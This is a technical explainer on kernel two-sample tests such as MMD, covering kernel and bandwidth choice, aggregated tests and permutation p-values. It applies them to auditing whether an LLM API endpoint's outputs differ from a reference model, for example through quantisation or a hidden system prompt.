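The one-hot kernel did better where answers are more constrained. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it detected 4-bit quantisation in 77% of audits, compared with 100% for the Hamming kernel. The one-hot kernel probably did better on code than on prose because short pieces of code repeat more often.

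The Hamming kernel outperformed the other tests except at detecting 16-bit precision. Its power to detect this change rose slowly as the samples grew from 10 to 100 completions per prompt, while other tests eventually detected it every time. Gao and colleagues suggest that the 16-bit and 32-bit models differ in ways the Hamming kernel doesn't capture well.

The way they drew the samples could also explain this result. They collected 15,000 completions per prompt from each 32-bit model and 5,000 from each altered version, then drew all their samples from these pools with replacement. At 100 completions per prompt, an audit would draw the same stored text twice about 25 times in the 16-bit sample, but only about 8 times in the 32-bit sample. The threshold came from pairs of samples from the same 32-bit pool, which would share about 17 stored texts. Samples from separate pools share only texts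 that both models happened to generate. Tests that count exact matches could therefore detect the different pools even if the models behaved identically. This would hardly affect the Hamming kernel, because a few repeated texts barely change the token frequencies. An experiment with fresh completions could show how much of the other tests' advantage is real.

### Tokens, characters and padding

Models with different tokenisers divide text differently, and many endpoints return text without its tokens. In those cases the auditor has to compare characters, which makes a test with the Hamming kernel less sensitive. With 250 completions from each model, the test's power to detect 4-bit quantisation of Llama 3 8B fell from 93% with tokens to 38% with characters. Collecting five times as many completions raised the power with characters to 100%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the much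 larger number of possible strings. Alignment may matter too, since replacing a word with a longer one shifts all the characters after it.

The Hamming kernel also needs completions of equal length, so Gao and colleagues pad the shorter ones on the right with a special symbol. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduces their test with strings of 1,000 characters, padded with −1. Fifty tokens of English are roughly 200 characters, so about four fifths of each string is padding. At positions where both models always have padding, it cancels out of MMD², but it makes any two completions look similar if the kernel measures the share of positions that match.

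When completions differ in length, the padding contributes to the statistic. The padding feature at position i averages to the probability that a completion has ended before i. The padding therefore adds the squared differences between the two models' probabilities, summed over positions, which is half the energy distance between their completion lengths. A tested model that writes the same kind of text but stops earlier will have a positive MMD² for this reason alone. An auditor who doesn't want length to count can cut all completions to the same number of tokens, but would then miss any change that appears only after the cut.

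Longer completions also make exact matches rarer. Gao and colleagues varied the maximum completion length from 1 to 50 tokens while keeping 250 completions per model. The classical tests improved slightly up to 5 tokens and then lost most of their power. The Hamming and all-substrings kernels lost much less. But answers from current models can run to thousands of tokens, and this comparison provides little evidence about texts of that length.

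### Kernels that compare meaning

An embedding model turns texts into vectors, placing those with similar meanings close together. An embedding kernel compares these vectors instead of the words. The simplest is the linear kernel e(y)·e(y′), whose MMD² is the squared distance between the two average vectors. It can miss the difference between a model that switches between two opposite answers and a reference model whose answers all lie halfway between them. A Gaussian kernel on the vectors also compares the spread and shape of the two distributions, if its bandwidth suits the data. *MMD-Flagger* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, tries both kernels on embedded outputs.

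A Gaussian kernel is characteristic for vectors, but not necessarily for the texts they represent. Leman, Bozkurt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* that different texts can have the same embedding, in which case no kernel on the vectors can distinguish them.

Embedding a text loses some information but can still increase the test's power. Leman and colleagues tested for the effect of a treatment on clinical notes and film reviews, each written by a language model in one of three tones. For the film reviews, a Gaussian kernel on embeddings reached a power of 89%. A kernel trained to find differences in the token sequences reached 45%, and a Gaussian kernel on the tokens did worse. For the clinical notes, the trained kernel on tokens did slightly better than the Gaussian kernel on embeddings, at 94% against 89%. The treatment changed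 the tone of the text, which an embedding model is likely to pick up, so these results may not carry over to other kinds of change.

Rauba and colleagues use embeddings because they want their test to ignore paraphrase. The test, which is related to MMD, computes the cosine similarities within the reference outputs and those between the two sets of outputs, then measures how far apart these two collections of similarities are. They say that finding no difference means only that the embeddings showed no shift in meaning. They also assume that pairs of texts that people find equally similar are equally far apart as embeddings.

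That assumption looks doubtful. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared embedding similarity with human ratings of 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the ratings for meaning and no significant correlation with the ratings for form. Using the same embedding model to match the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation for meaning to 0.61. In one example, two answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave them 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

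In a larger set of 500 pairs of answers, embedding similarity was almost uncorrelated with similarity in length (0.08) or in the use of headings (−0.02). It was also only weakly correlated with similarity in the use of lists (0.14), the feature that best predicted the human ratings for form. An embedding can therefore miss differences in length and formatting as well as paraphrasing.

Qiu and colleagues also compared 18 models on a scale where 1 means answers from different models are as alike as answers from the same model, and 0 means they are no more alike than randomly chosen answers. The models scored 0.91 for embedding similarity, 0.24 for the use of headings and 0.10 for the way they end an answer. A two-sample test could probably still separate the models by their embeddings, despite the high score. The average embedding distance was 0.101 within a model and 0.176 between models.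 For a kernel equal to the cosine similarity, this gives an average MMD² of 2 × (0.176 − 0.101) = 0.15 per prompt.

A change in formatting alone would be harder to detect with an embedding kernel. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that the share of answers with Markdown tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between a preview and a stable release of a Gemini model. In samples of 250 answers from each release, about 2 answers would have tables in the first and 35 in the second. Counting tables would easily reveal this difference, but an embedding kernel might give it little weight.

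Switching to another embedding model may not help. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) measured the distances between 32 models from their answers to 10,000 prompts, then repeated the measurement with three other embedding models, one of them 73 times smaller. The new distances had a rank correlation of at least 0.92 with the original ones. This agreement is reassuring for a broad map of models, but the embedding models could agree because they all miss the same differences. Qiu and colleagues also got similar results with two other embedding models.

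Embeddings are most useful when the wording will differ anyway. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) tests ways to detect whether one chatbot uses a copy of another's system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. Each measure's score is the probability that it ranks a chatbot with the copied prompt above an unrelated one. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a measure based on word frequencies scored 0.93 when both chatbots used the same underlying model, but 0.77 when the models differed. An embedding measure's score fell less, from 0.99 to 0.89.

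*Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) applies the energy distance to embedded answers. It also changes the null hypothesis so that the effects of irrelevant rewordings of a question don't count as a difference. The auditor can then specify which variation to ignore, without relying on the embedding model to remove it.

An auditor can also combine kernels, because the sum of two kernels is a kernel and its MMD² is the sum of their MMD² values. Combining an embedding kernel with one that compares headings and tables would cover both meaning and format. Leman and colleagues always give some weight to a characteristic kernel on the original data, so that the combination is also characteristic. However, an added kernel also adds noise, which can weaken the test when the kernel contributes no useful signal.

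### Test results, labels and tool choices

Some outputs come with an obvious feature, such as whether a program passes its tests. The average of r is then the pass rate, and for a single prompt MMD² is the squared difference between the two pass rates. This feature is easy to interpret, but it treats all failures the same. Gao and colleagues compared a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B with the version that the company Perplexity was serving. The 4-bit copy solved 0% of the HumanEval problems and Perplexity's version solved 6%, so they would look almost identical under a pass/fail kernel. But Perplexity's version wrote incorrect code, while the 4-bit copy produced nonsense, such as a word followed by a string of exclamation marks.

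A category kernel allows more than two outcomes. It is the one-hot kernel applied to labels instead of texts, and its MMD² is the sum of the squared differences in label frequencies. With only a few labels, exact matches are common even in small samples. The kernel is characteristic for the labels, but it cannot detect differences within a category.

For an agent, the label can be the tool it chooses. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a model a task and several tools that do the same thing. To schedule a team meeting, for example, it can call create_event, schedule_meeting, add_event or book_calendar_event. The kernel is 1 if two outputs answer the same request with the same tool, and 0 otherwise. Making no call and making a malformed call are separate categories. The labels don't include the details passed to the tool, so an agent that books the meeting for the wrong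 day looks the same as one that books it correctly.

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when a provider adds a hidden system prompt without changing the model. They gave five models three system prompts each and compared the outputs with those from the same model without a system prompt. The test found a difference in 10 of the 15 cases with the Hamming kernel, 3 with an embedding kernel and 1 with the tool-choice kernel. Wang and colleagues count all of these as false positives because they want to know whether the provider has replaced the model. But a system prompt can change the distribution of outputs, so the Hamming kernel's 10 detections may be correct for a customer who wants to know about any change in the service.

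## How are the bandwidth and other kernel settings chosen?

A Gaussian kernel on embeddings scores the similarity of two outputs as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their embeddings and σ is the bandwidth. Outputs one bandwidth apart score 0.61, and outputs three bandwidths apart score 0.01. The bandwidth sets how close two outputs must be to count as similar, and a test with a poorly chosen bandwidth can miss a difference that it would easily detect with another.

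As σ shrinks towards zero, the kernel approaches the one-hot kernel on embeddings, where identical vectors score 1 and different vectors score 0. If no vector repeats, the unbiased estimate of MMD² goes to 0 and the biased estimate goes to 1/n + 1/m (0.008 for two batches of 250), whichever models the outputs came from.

As σ grows, exp(−d²/2σ²) approaches 1 − d²/2σ². Putting that into the formula for MMD² gives

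MMD² ≈ (2E‖a − b‖² − E‖a − a′‖² − E‖b − b′‖²)/2σ² = ‖E[a] − E[b]‖²/σ²

When the bandwidth σ is large, the spread of each distribution cancels out and only the difference between the average vectors remains, so the test becomes the linear-kernel test. Dividing by a large σ² makes the test statistic tiny, but it shrinks the values from shuffled labels by the same factor, so the test still works.

### A difference that a wide kernel misses

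Suppose each output's embedding is a single number. The reference model's numbers follow the standard normal distribution, with density φ(x). The tested model's numbers have density φ(x)(1 + cos 2πx), which is the same bell curve with ripples, so they bunch around whole numbers and avoid the halves. Both distributions have a mean of 0, and their variances agree to six decimal places. Ignoring some negligible terms,

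MMD² = σ/(2√(2 + σ²)) · exp(−4π²σ²/(2 + σ²))

The table compares this with the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate when both batches of 250 outputs come from the reference model.

| Bandwidth | MMD² | Noise | MMD² ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00035 | 0.00025 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.0035 | 0.0008 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.0024 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.0021 | 0.0037 | 0.6 |
| 0.96 | 0.000001 | 0.0031 | 0.0003 |

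The test would detect the ripples almost every time with a bandwidth of 0.1, but it would need more than a million outputs from each model with a bandwidth of 0.96.

The reason is easiest to see in a formula from Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*. For any kernel that depends only on the difference between two vectors,

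MMD²(P, Q) = ∫ s(w) |Φ_P(w) − Φ_Q(w)|² dw

where Φ_P(w), the characteristic function, measures how strongly the distribution P ripples at frequency w. The kernel supplies the weights s(w). For the Gaussian kernel they are proportional to exp(−σ²w²/2), so a wide kernel gives almost no weight to fast ripples.

### The median heuristic

The last row of the table is the choice that the most common rule would make. The median heuristic sets the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of outputs in the pooled samples, which is about 0.96 here. The rule adapts to the scale of the data, so multiplying every embedding by ten changes nothing. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*, call it a reasonable first guess for many types of data, and researchers still use it routinely. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection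 and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, for example, adopt it to look for changes in malware over time. (The details vary. Some authors leave the 2 out of the kernel's denominator, which makes the same rule narrower by a factor of √2. The formula in the malware study divides by the median distance without squaring it, so taken literally its results would depend on the units.)

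The median heuristic fails when the typical distance between points is on a different scale from the difference between the models. Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023) tested this in *MMD-FUSE* with points in four tight clusters, centred at (±20, ±20), where one distribution had a slightly wider spread in one cluster. The median distance between points was about 40, but the spread within a cluster was about 1, and the test with the median bandwidth had very low power.

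An audit with several prompts can have the same structure, because the answers to each prompt tend to form a cluster. With 25 equally likely prompts, about 96% of pairs mix answers to different prompts, so the pooled median mostly measures how far apart the topics are. A kernel that compares only answers to the same prompt never uses those pairs, so the auditor should leave them out of the median too.

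### Choosing the bandwidth for power

Instead of guessing, an auditor can look for the bandwidth that should give the highest power. With n outputs from each model and n fairly large,

power ≈ Φ(√n · MMD²/σ₁ − c/(√n · σ₁))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, σ₁/√n is the standard deviation of the MMD² estimate when the models differ, and c/n is the threshold. As n grows, c settles down to a constant, so the first term dominates. The best kernel is then roughly the one with the largest ratio

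J = MMD²/σ₁

Sutherland and others proposed this criterion for the full MMD estimate in 2017. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proved that, with enough data, maximising an estimate of J finds the best kernel in the chosen family. Maximising MMD² alone doesn't make sense, because multiplying the kernel by 1,000 multiplies MMD² by 1,000 without changing the test. Liu and colleagues also found that maximising MMD² alone worked worse in practice.

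The criterion works less well with small samples because it ignores the second term. In the ripple example, J is about 0.26 at every bandwidth from 0.001 to 0.1, but with 250 outputs from each model, the test detects the ripples only about 40% of the time at 0.001 and nearly always at 0.1. Liu and colleagues add a small constant to the estimated variance, which makes very narrow kernels less likely to be chosen. An auditor could also set a minimum bandwidth or keep the second term.

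For some differences no single bandwidth works well. Liu and colleagues use an example with nine clusters in the same positions under both distributions. The clusters are round in one distribution, but in the other their shape varies from cluster to cluster. A Gaussian kernel measures distance in the same way everywhere, so it can't adapt to each shape. Their solution is a deep kernel, which passes the data through a neural network φ before comparing them:

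k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

κ and q are simple kernels, such as Gaussians, where κ compares the network's features and q compares the original inputs. The small number ε keeps some weight on q, so the combined kernel still responds to differences that the network has discarded. Training adjusts the network and the bandwidths together to maximise the estimate of J.

A simpler way to learn a test is to train a classifier to guess which model wrote each output, then check its accuracy on new outputs. Liu and colleagues show that this is also a kernel test. If the kernel is ¼ when the classifier assigns both outputs to the reference model and 0 otherwise, the MMD equals the absolute difference between the accuracy and one half. The test counts confident and marginal guesses equally, which adds noise. Training the classifier also fixes the whole comparison, whereas training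 a deep kernel fixes only the features, and the new outputs determine their weights.

### Choosing and testing on the same outputs

An auditor who tries ten bandwidths on the same outputs and reports the smallest p-value will flag identical models as different more than 5% of the time at α = 0.05. If the ten tests were independent, the rate would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The real rate is lower because neighbouring bandwidths give similar results. Tuning a neural-network kernel on the test data is riskier, because the network has enough parameters to pick up accidental differences between any two samples. According to *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021), a test that maximises the estimate of J on its own test data rejects a true null hypothesis "far too often".

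The error arises because the kernel is chosen to suit the real labels and then reused on the shuffled ones, which gives the real labels an advantage. Repeating the selection for every shuffle would fix this, but 1,000 shuffles would then require training 1,000 networks. The usual alternative is data splitting, where the kernel is chosen on one part of the data and the test is run on the rest.

Splitting the data reduces power because fewer outputs are left for the test. With half the outputs, the noise in MMD² under the null hypothesis doubles. But if the training part is very small, the kernel will overfit, as *Meta Two-Sample Testing* notes. In a small simulation, *Asymptotically Optimal One- and Two-Sample Testing with Kernels* (2019) set aside a quarter or a half of the data, and the chosen bandwidth came close to the best one. The paper leaves open how much data to set aside in general.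 In *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2020) instead use all the data both to choose the kernel and to run the test, and correct the null distribution for the selection. Biggs and colleagues report that this test has low power in practice.

The median heuristic doesn't require splitting the data. It sets the bandwidth from the pooled outputs without their model labels, so shuffling the labels wouldn't change the bandwidth. Biggs and colleagues prove that any kernel setting chosen without the labels keeps the false positive rate at or below α, provided that shuffling is valid. An auditor can therefore use all the outputs to rescale the embeddings or learn new features, as long as the procedure doesn't use the labels.

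### Testing many bandwidths at once

*MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021) introduced MMDAgg, which runs a separate test for each bandwidth on all the data and declares a difference if any test detects one. Each test then needs a stricter significance level. With ten bandwidths, testing each at 0.5% would keep the overall false positive rate below 5%, but this is stricter than necessary when the test results are correlated.

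MMDAgg estimates how strict the level has to be. It uses one set of shuffles to compute the threshold for each bandwidth at any level, and a second set to estimate how often at least one bandwidth exceeds its threshold by chance. It then repeatedly halves the range of possible levels to find the most lenient one that keeps this frequency at or below α. A benchmark in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) uses 1,999 resamples in each set and 50 halving steps.

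MMD-FUSE combines the bandwidths into one statistic. The obvious candidate is the largest MMD² over all of them, but *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) explains that this maximum rises as kernels are added, even irrelevant ones. The scale of MMD² also depends on the bandwidth, so some kernels would dominate for no good reason. With K kernels, Biggs and colleagues use

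FUSE = (1/λ) log[(1/K) Σₖ exp(λ · MMD²ₖ/√Nₖ)]

Nₖ is the sum of the squared kernel values over all pairs in the pooled sample, divided by n(n − 1). It puts the kernels on a common scale. The rest of the formula is a soft maximum, which is close to the largest value but depends on all of them. In the experiments, λ is about n.

In the ripple example, the normalised values at bandwidths of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.96 are about 0.007, 0.061 and 0. With λ = 250, they combine to 0.057, so the two unhelpful bandwidths hardly reduce the result. With K kernels, the soft maximum is at most (log K)/λ below the largest value, so adding unhelpful kernels lowers it only slightly.

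Calibration uses one set of label shuffles. The program computes FUSE for the real labels and for each shuffle, then sets the threshold from those values. The bandwidths and Nₖ stay the same across shuffles because they depend only on the pooled data.

Both methods still need a sensible range of bandwidths. Biggs and colleagues use ten evenly spaced bandwidths for a Gaussian kernel and ten for a Laplace kernel, which has heavier tails. The bandwidths run from half the 5th percentile of the pairwise distances to twice the 95th. In the ripple example, the Gaussian bandwidths would run from about 0.04 to 5.5. Only the smallest is narrow enough to detect the ripples, and none of the ten would detect much finer ones.

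To compare the tests on real data, Biggs and colleagues used two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. The second is a later collection that its creators designed to match the first. Each test had 2,021 images from each set, and those that split the data used 1,000 for training and 1,021 for testing. These are the detection rates at α = 0.05 over 1,000 repetitions:

| Test | Split the data? | Power |
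|---|---|---|
| MMD-FUSE | No | 94% |
| MMDAgg | No | 88% |
| Deep kernel | Yes | 74% |
| Gaussian kernel, median bandwidth | No | 68% |
| Better of two classifier tests | Yes | 53% |
| Gaussian kernel, tuned bandwidth | Yes | 32% |

Tuning a bandwidth on half the images did worse than using the median heuristic on all of them. The ranking of the tests varied between experiments. In the eight other comparisons, MMD-FUSE and MMDAgg had similar power, and on galaxy photographs the deep kernel became more powerful than both as the sample size grew. MMD-FUSE's clearest advantage over MMDAgg was its speed.

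*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) applies the same soft maximum to a rescaled version of MMD. A kernel can also be designed to ignore certain kinds of variation. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (Giacofci, Meynaoui and Podgorny, 2026) averages a kernel over a set of transformations, such as shifts in time, so that two recordings of the same heartbeat count as equal even if one starts later. Ignoring shifts could help with text, because one extra word at the start can make the Hamming kernel treat two nearly identical texts as very different. However, averaging that kernel over all circular shifts would also discard word order, leaving only a comparison of how often each token occurs. The paper's method also starts from a characteristic kernel, which the Hamming kernel isn't.

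### Long embedding vectors

Text embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and most of them may be unrelated to a change in a model's behaviour. Reddi and colleagues compared two normal distributions whose means differed by 1 in a single coordinate, then added more coordinates that were the same in both. The test's power fell as they added coordinates, at every bandwidth they tried.

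With a linear kernel and a variance of 1 in each coordinate, MMD² stays at 1 however many coordinates there are, but the noise is √(8d)/n for d coordinates and n outputs from each model. With 250 outputs from each model, MMD² is 8.8 times the noise in 100 dimensions, 2.8 times in 1,000 and only 1.6 times in 3,072. To keep the ratio constant, the sample size has to grow in proportion to √d. A Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth gives almost the same ratios, because in many dimensions nearly all pairs are about equally far apart, and over such a narrow range of distances the kernel is close to a straight line. It therefore mostly compares averages in practice, although it is characteristic in theory.

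Other researchers had reported that kernel tests cope well with high dimensions. Reddi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the examples used. If the means differ by 1 in every coordinate, each new coordinate adds evidence, so the power need not fall. They argue that a fair comparison keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, constant as the dimension grows. That is reasonable for judging a method, but a change to a language model could shift one direction of the embedding or hundreds, and an auditor can't assume either.

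Tests on real embeddings should do better than these figures suggest, because the embeddings' coordinates are correlated. With the linear kernel, the noise depends on the directions in which the outputs vary. A vector of 3,072 numbers that varies equally along 50 directions and hardly at all along the others behaves like one with 50 dimensions.

The median heuristic does reasonably well here, though not always. It gave the highest power in the example with normal distributions, but much wider bandwidths worked better when Reddi and colleagues used Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) calculates that the heuristic's squared bandwidth is about twice the total variance of the data, and describes this as a reasonable default for detecting a difference in means.

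Many auditors first scale each embedding to length 1. The squared distance between two vectors is then 2 − 2cos θ, where cos θ is their cosine similarity, and the Gaussian kernel becomes exp(−(1 − cos θ)/σ²). At the average cosine distances that Qiu and colleagues measured within and between models (0.101 and 0.176), σ = 1 gives kernel values of 0.90 and 0.84, so the kernel is nearly linear and differs little from cosine similarity. With σ = 0.1, both values are below 0.0001, and the test does little more than detect duplicates. The median heuristic would give a σ between these, probably around 0.5. Scaling to length 1 also removes differences in vector length, which may matter.

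Reducing the number of dimensions can help if the dropped ones are mostly noise. Principal component analysis, for example, keeps the directions in which the data vary most. An auditor can fit it in advance on other text, or on the pooled outputs without model labels, and neither choice raises the false positive rate. But the directions with the most variation may reflect topic or length, and the analysis may drop the direction in which the models differ. Keeping only the directions that best separate the two models avoids this problem but uses the labels, so it requires splitting the data.

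Xu and colleagues give an extreme example from the related problem of testing whether two variables are independent. In it, two random numbers are unrelated except that the fifteenth decimal place of the second is copied from the first. A test based on distances would need an impractically large amount of data to detect this dependence, but a test using only the fifteenth decimal place would need very little.

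### Tuning on deliberate changes

An auditor who has a model's weights can often avoid splitting the endpoint's answers. They can make altered copies, for example by quantising the model or adding a watermark, and choose the kernel and bandwidth that best detect these changes. They then fix the settings and test fresh answers from the endpoint. The simulated audits by Gao and colleagues can guide the choice of kernel in this way. All the tuning data come from models the auditor runs, so tuning takes computing time but uses no paid answers. The main risk is that the provider may have made a different kind of change, which the chosen settings detect poorly.

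Combining kernels with MMD-FUSE could reduce this risk. The kernels don't all have to be Gaussian, so the set could include a Hamming kernel, several bandwidths on embeddings and a kernel that compares formatting. Biggs and colleagues tested MMD-FUSE on simulated points and images, so the power they measured may not carry over to text.

More elaborate tuning doesn't always help with text, as Leman and colleagues found with their film reviews. Training can choose only among the features it is given, and in that case a good embedding helped more than a tuned kernel.

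## How large must the discrepancy be before it counts as a difference?

The right threshold for MMD² depends on how much a model's answers vary, because that determines how large the estimate tends to be by chance.

If an auditor counts 50 refusals in 250 answers from the reference model and 70 in 250 from the tested model, and uses a kernel that is 1 when both answers are refusals and 0 otherwise, the unbiased estimate of MMD² is 0.0049. When both models have a true refusal rate of 24%, the estimate exceeds about 0.0041 by chance in 5% of audits, so 0.0049 counts as a difference at α = 0.05. When both models refuse half the time, the 5% threshold is about 0.0057, so the same estimate doesn't count as a difference.

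### What chance produces

Gretton and colleagues worked out how the estimate behaves when the two models are identical. With n outputs from each model, as n grows,

n · MMD²_u → 2 Σₗ λₗ(Zₗ² − 1)

where the Zₗ are independent standard normal variables. Each Zₗ² follows a chi-squared distribution with an average of 1, so every term in the sum averages zero. The weights λₗ measure how much the outputs' features vary in each direction. The refusal kernel has only one feature and so only one weight, p(1 − p), which is 0.18 for a refusal rate of 24% and 0.25 for a rate of 50%. A text kernel can have thousands of weights, and they depend on the model's whole output distribution, which the auditor doesn't know.

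This distribution is lopsided. With a single weight, the estimate is slightly negative about 68% of the time and occasionally large and positive, so the usual threshold of two standard deviations above the average gives the wrong error rate.

Gretton and colleagues derive a threshold that is safe for every possible distribution, but it is very strict. In the refusal example, it would require a gap of 78 refusals between the two batches, while the ordinary test requires only 19. One can also estimate the weights from the data, or fit a standard curve with the same average and spread. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022), in *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test*, point out that the fitted curves come with no guarantee about false positives. Estimating the weights has a guarantee for large samples, but only if the kernel stays fixed as the sample grows, which excludes a bandwidth chosen from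 the data.

### Shuffling the labels

Most kernel tests avoid the problem by using the outputs themselves to find the threshold. The permutation test works as follows:

1. Pool the outputs from both models and compute the statistic with the real labels. Call it T₀.
2. Shuffle the labels at random, keeping the same number for each model, and recompute the statistic. Do this B times to get T₁, …, T_B.
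3. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as T₀. Call this number b.
4. Compute p = (b + 1)/(B + 1), and declare a difference if p ≤ α.

Each completion keeps its prompt when its label changes. The similarity of two completions doesn't depend on their labels, so a program can compute the pairwise scores once and add them up differently for each shuffle.

This controls the false positive rate because the pooled outputs are exchangeable if the models are identical and the outputs are independent. Every way of assigning the labels is then equally likely, so the real labelling is one more random shuffle, and T₀ is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values.

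Let k be α(B + 1), rounded down. The test declares a difference only if at most k of the B + 1 values, counting T₀ itself, are at least as large as T₀. At most k values can meet this condition, because if more did, the smallest of them would have more than k values at least as large as it, counting itself. So the probability that T₀ is one of them is at most k/(B + 1), which is at most α.

The proof holds for any sample size and any statistic, so a badly chosen kernel will miss differences but won't raise the false positive rate. The proof assumes exchangeability, which can fail when outputs share a source of variation, such as a conversation.

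The shuffles also have to come from a suitable set. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) shows why with "balanced" permutations, where each new sample takes exactly half its members from each original sample. These mix the two samples as evenly as possible, which chance rarely does, so the shuffled statistics tend to be too small and the test raises too many false alarms. The paper's proof requires the permutations to form a group in the mathematical sense, meaning that applying one after another, or undoing one, always gives another permutation in the set. The balanced permutations don't form a group, though the full set of permutations does.

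### The six completions again

Earlier, three completions from Model A and three from Model B gave an unbiased MMD² of 10/27. There are only 20 ways to divide six completions into two labelled sets of three, so we can try all of them:

| Unbiased MMD² | Number of splits |
|---|---|
| 10/27 | 6 |
| 0 | 8 |
| −10/27 | 6 |

The real split ties with five others for the largest value, so the p-value is 6/20 = 0.30. The test therefore gives no evidence of a difference, although Model A began every answer with "yes" and Model B with "no". One of the other five is the real split with the two models' names swapped. Another puts "yes I can", "yes I will" and "no I will" on one side. It separates the first words less than the real split does, but it separates the second and third words more, and the total is the same.

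With a kernel that compared only the first word, MMD² would be largest for just two of the 20 splits, the real one and the same split with the two sets swapped, so p would be 0.10. That is the lowest p-value possible with three outputs from each model, because swapping the sets never changes MMD². Four outputs from each model allow 70 splits and a lowest p-value of 0.029, so four is the smallest equal sample size that can reach α = 0.05.

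### Why the formula adds one

The 20 splits include the real one, and so does the count of six. With 500 outputs, there are far too many splits to try them all, so the auditor has to use a random selection, which almost certainly leaves out the real one. Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator includes it.

Some papers omit this step. Gao and colleagues, for example, define the p-value as b/B, the proportion of shuffled values that reach T₀. Even when the models are identical, T₀ is larger than all B shuffled values with probability 1/(B + 1). The p-value is then zero, which wrongly implies that identical models could not have produced the observed result.

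Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculate that rejecting when b/B ≤ α gives a false positive rate of (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. At α = 0.05, the rate is 9.5% with 20 shuffles and 5.1% with 1,000. The error is harmless in Gao and colleagues' main experiments, which used 1,000 simulated values and declared a difference only when p was strictly below 0.05.

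It matters more when someone runs many tests at very strict levels. Phipson and Smyth give the example of a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene differs between the groups, about 30 of the bare proportions will be zero. Correcting for the number of tests can't remove these false positives, because zero is below any threshold. Someone who tested 100 unchanged endpoints every day, also with 1,000 shuffles each, would get about 36 false zeros in a year.

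The number of shuffles also limits how small the p-value can be. With 1,000 shuffles it can't go below 1/1,001, so a test at α = 0.0005 could never detect a difference. The random choice of shuffles also adds noise. If trying every split would give p = 0.05, the p-value from 1,000 random shuffles has a standard deviation of about 0.007. An auditor should therefore fix the number of shuffles and the random seed in advance, so that nobody can rerun a borderline test until it gives the desired answer.

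### Shuffling outputs, not similarity scores

The test by Rauba and colleagues compares similarity scores within the reference set with scores between the two sets. They warn against pooling the scores and shuffling them directly, because the scores are correlated and therefore not guaranteed to be exchangeable.

With 250 outputs from each model, there are 31,125 pairs within the reference set and 62,500 between the sets. The similarity scores for these 93,625 pairs come from only 500 outputs. One unusual reference answer lowers 249 scores within its set and 250 between the sets, so the scores contain much less information than the same number of independent scores would.

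The resulting error can be large. Suppose two identical models each refuse 20% of the time, and the kernel is 1 when two answers are both refusals or both non-refusals. The gap between the average similarity within the reference set and the average similarity between the sets has a standard deviation of about 0.021, but shuffling the scores would give an estimate of about 0.003. A two-sided test at α = 0.05 based on those shuffles would find a difference between the identical models about 77% of the time. Shuffling the outputs and recomputing the scores for each new grouping avoids this error, because all of an output's similarities move with it to its new group.

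### Other ways to find the threshold

An auditor who can run the reference model can also simulate the null distribution by repeatedly drawing both samples from that model, as Gao and colleagues did in their main experiments. One set of simulations gives a threshold for every endpoint tested with the same prompts and sample size. With the Hamming kernel at α = 0.05, the measured false positive rates for eight models ranged from 4% to 7%, with standard errors of about one percentage point.

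Simulation needs many more outputs than permutation. A thousand pairs of fresh samples, with 250 answers per sample, would take 500,000 completions. Rauba and colleagues prefer permutation because calls to the model are usually the main expense, and shuffling reuses the outputs already collected. Simulation is also impossible when the reference is an endpoint's behaviour last month and only a few hundred answers remain.

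Gao and colleagues note that permutation may have less power. When the models differ, the pool contains both kinds of output, and this extra variety can raise the threshold. In their experiments, though, the two methods showed the same trends.

The wild bootstrap, a variant for samples of equal size, pairs each output from one model with an output from the other and gives each pair a random plus or minus sign when recomputing the statistic. *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* proves for a related test that this is the same as swapping the two outputs in each pair with probability ½. The wild bootstrap is therefore a permutation test restricted to swaps within pairs, and it controls the false positive rate at any sample size if the pairs are independent. The restriction leaves fewer possible arrangements. Three pairs allow only eight, so the lowest possible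 p-value is 0.25, compared with 0.10 for the unrestricted permutation test. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) extends the method to unequal samples and to observations that depend on their neighbours in time, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

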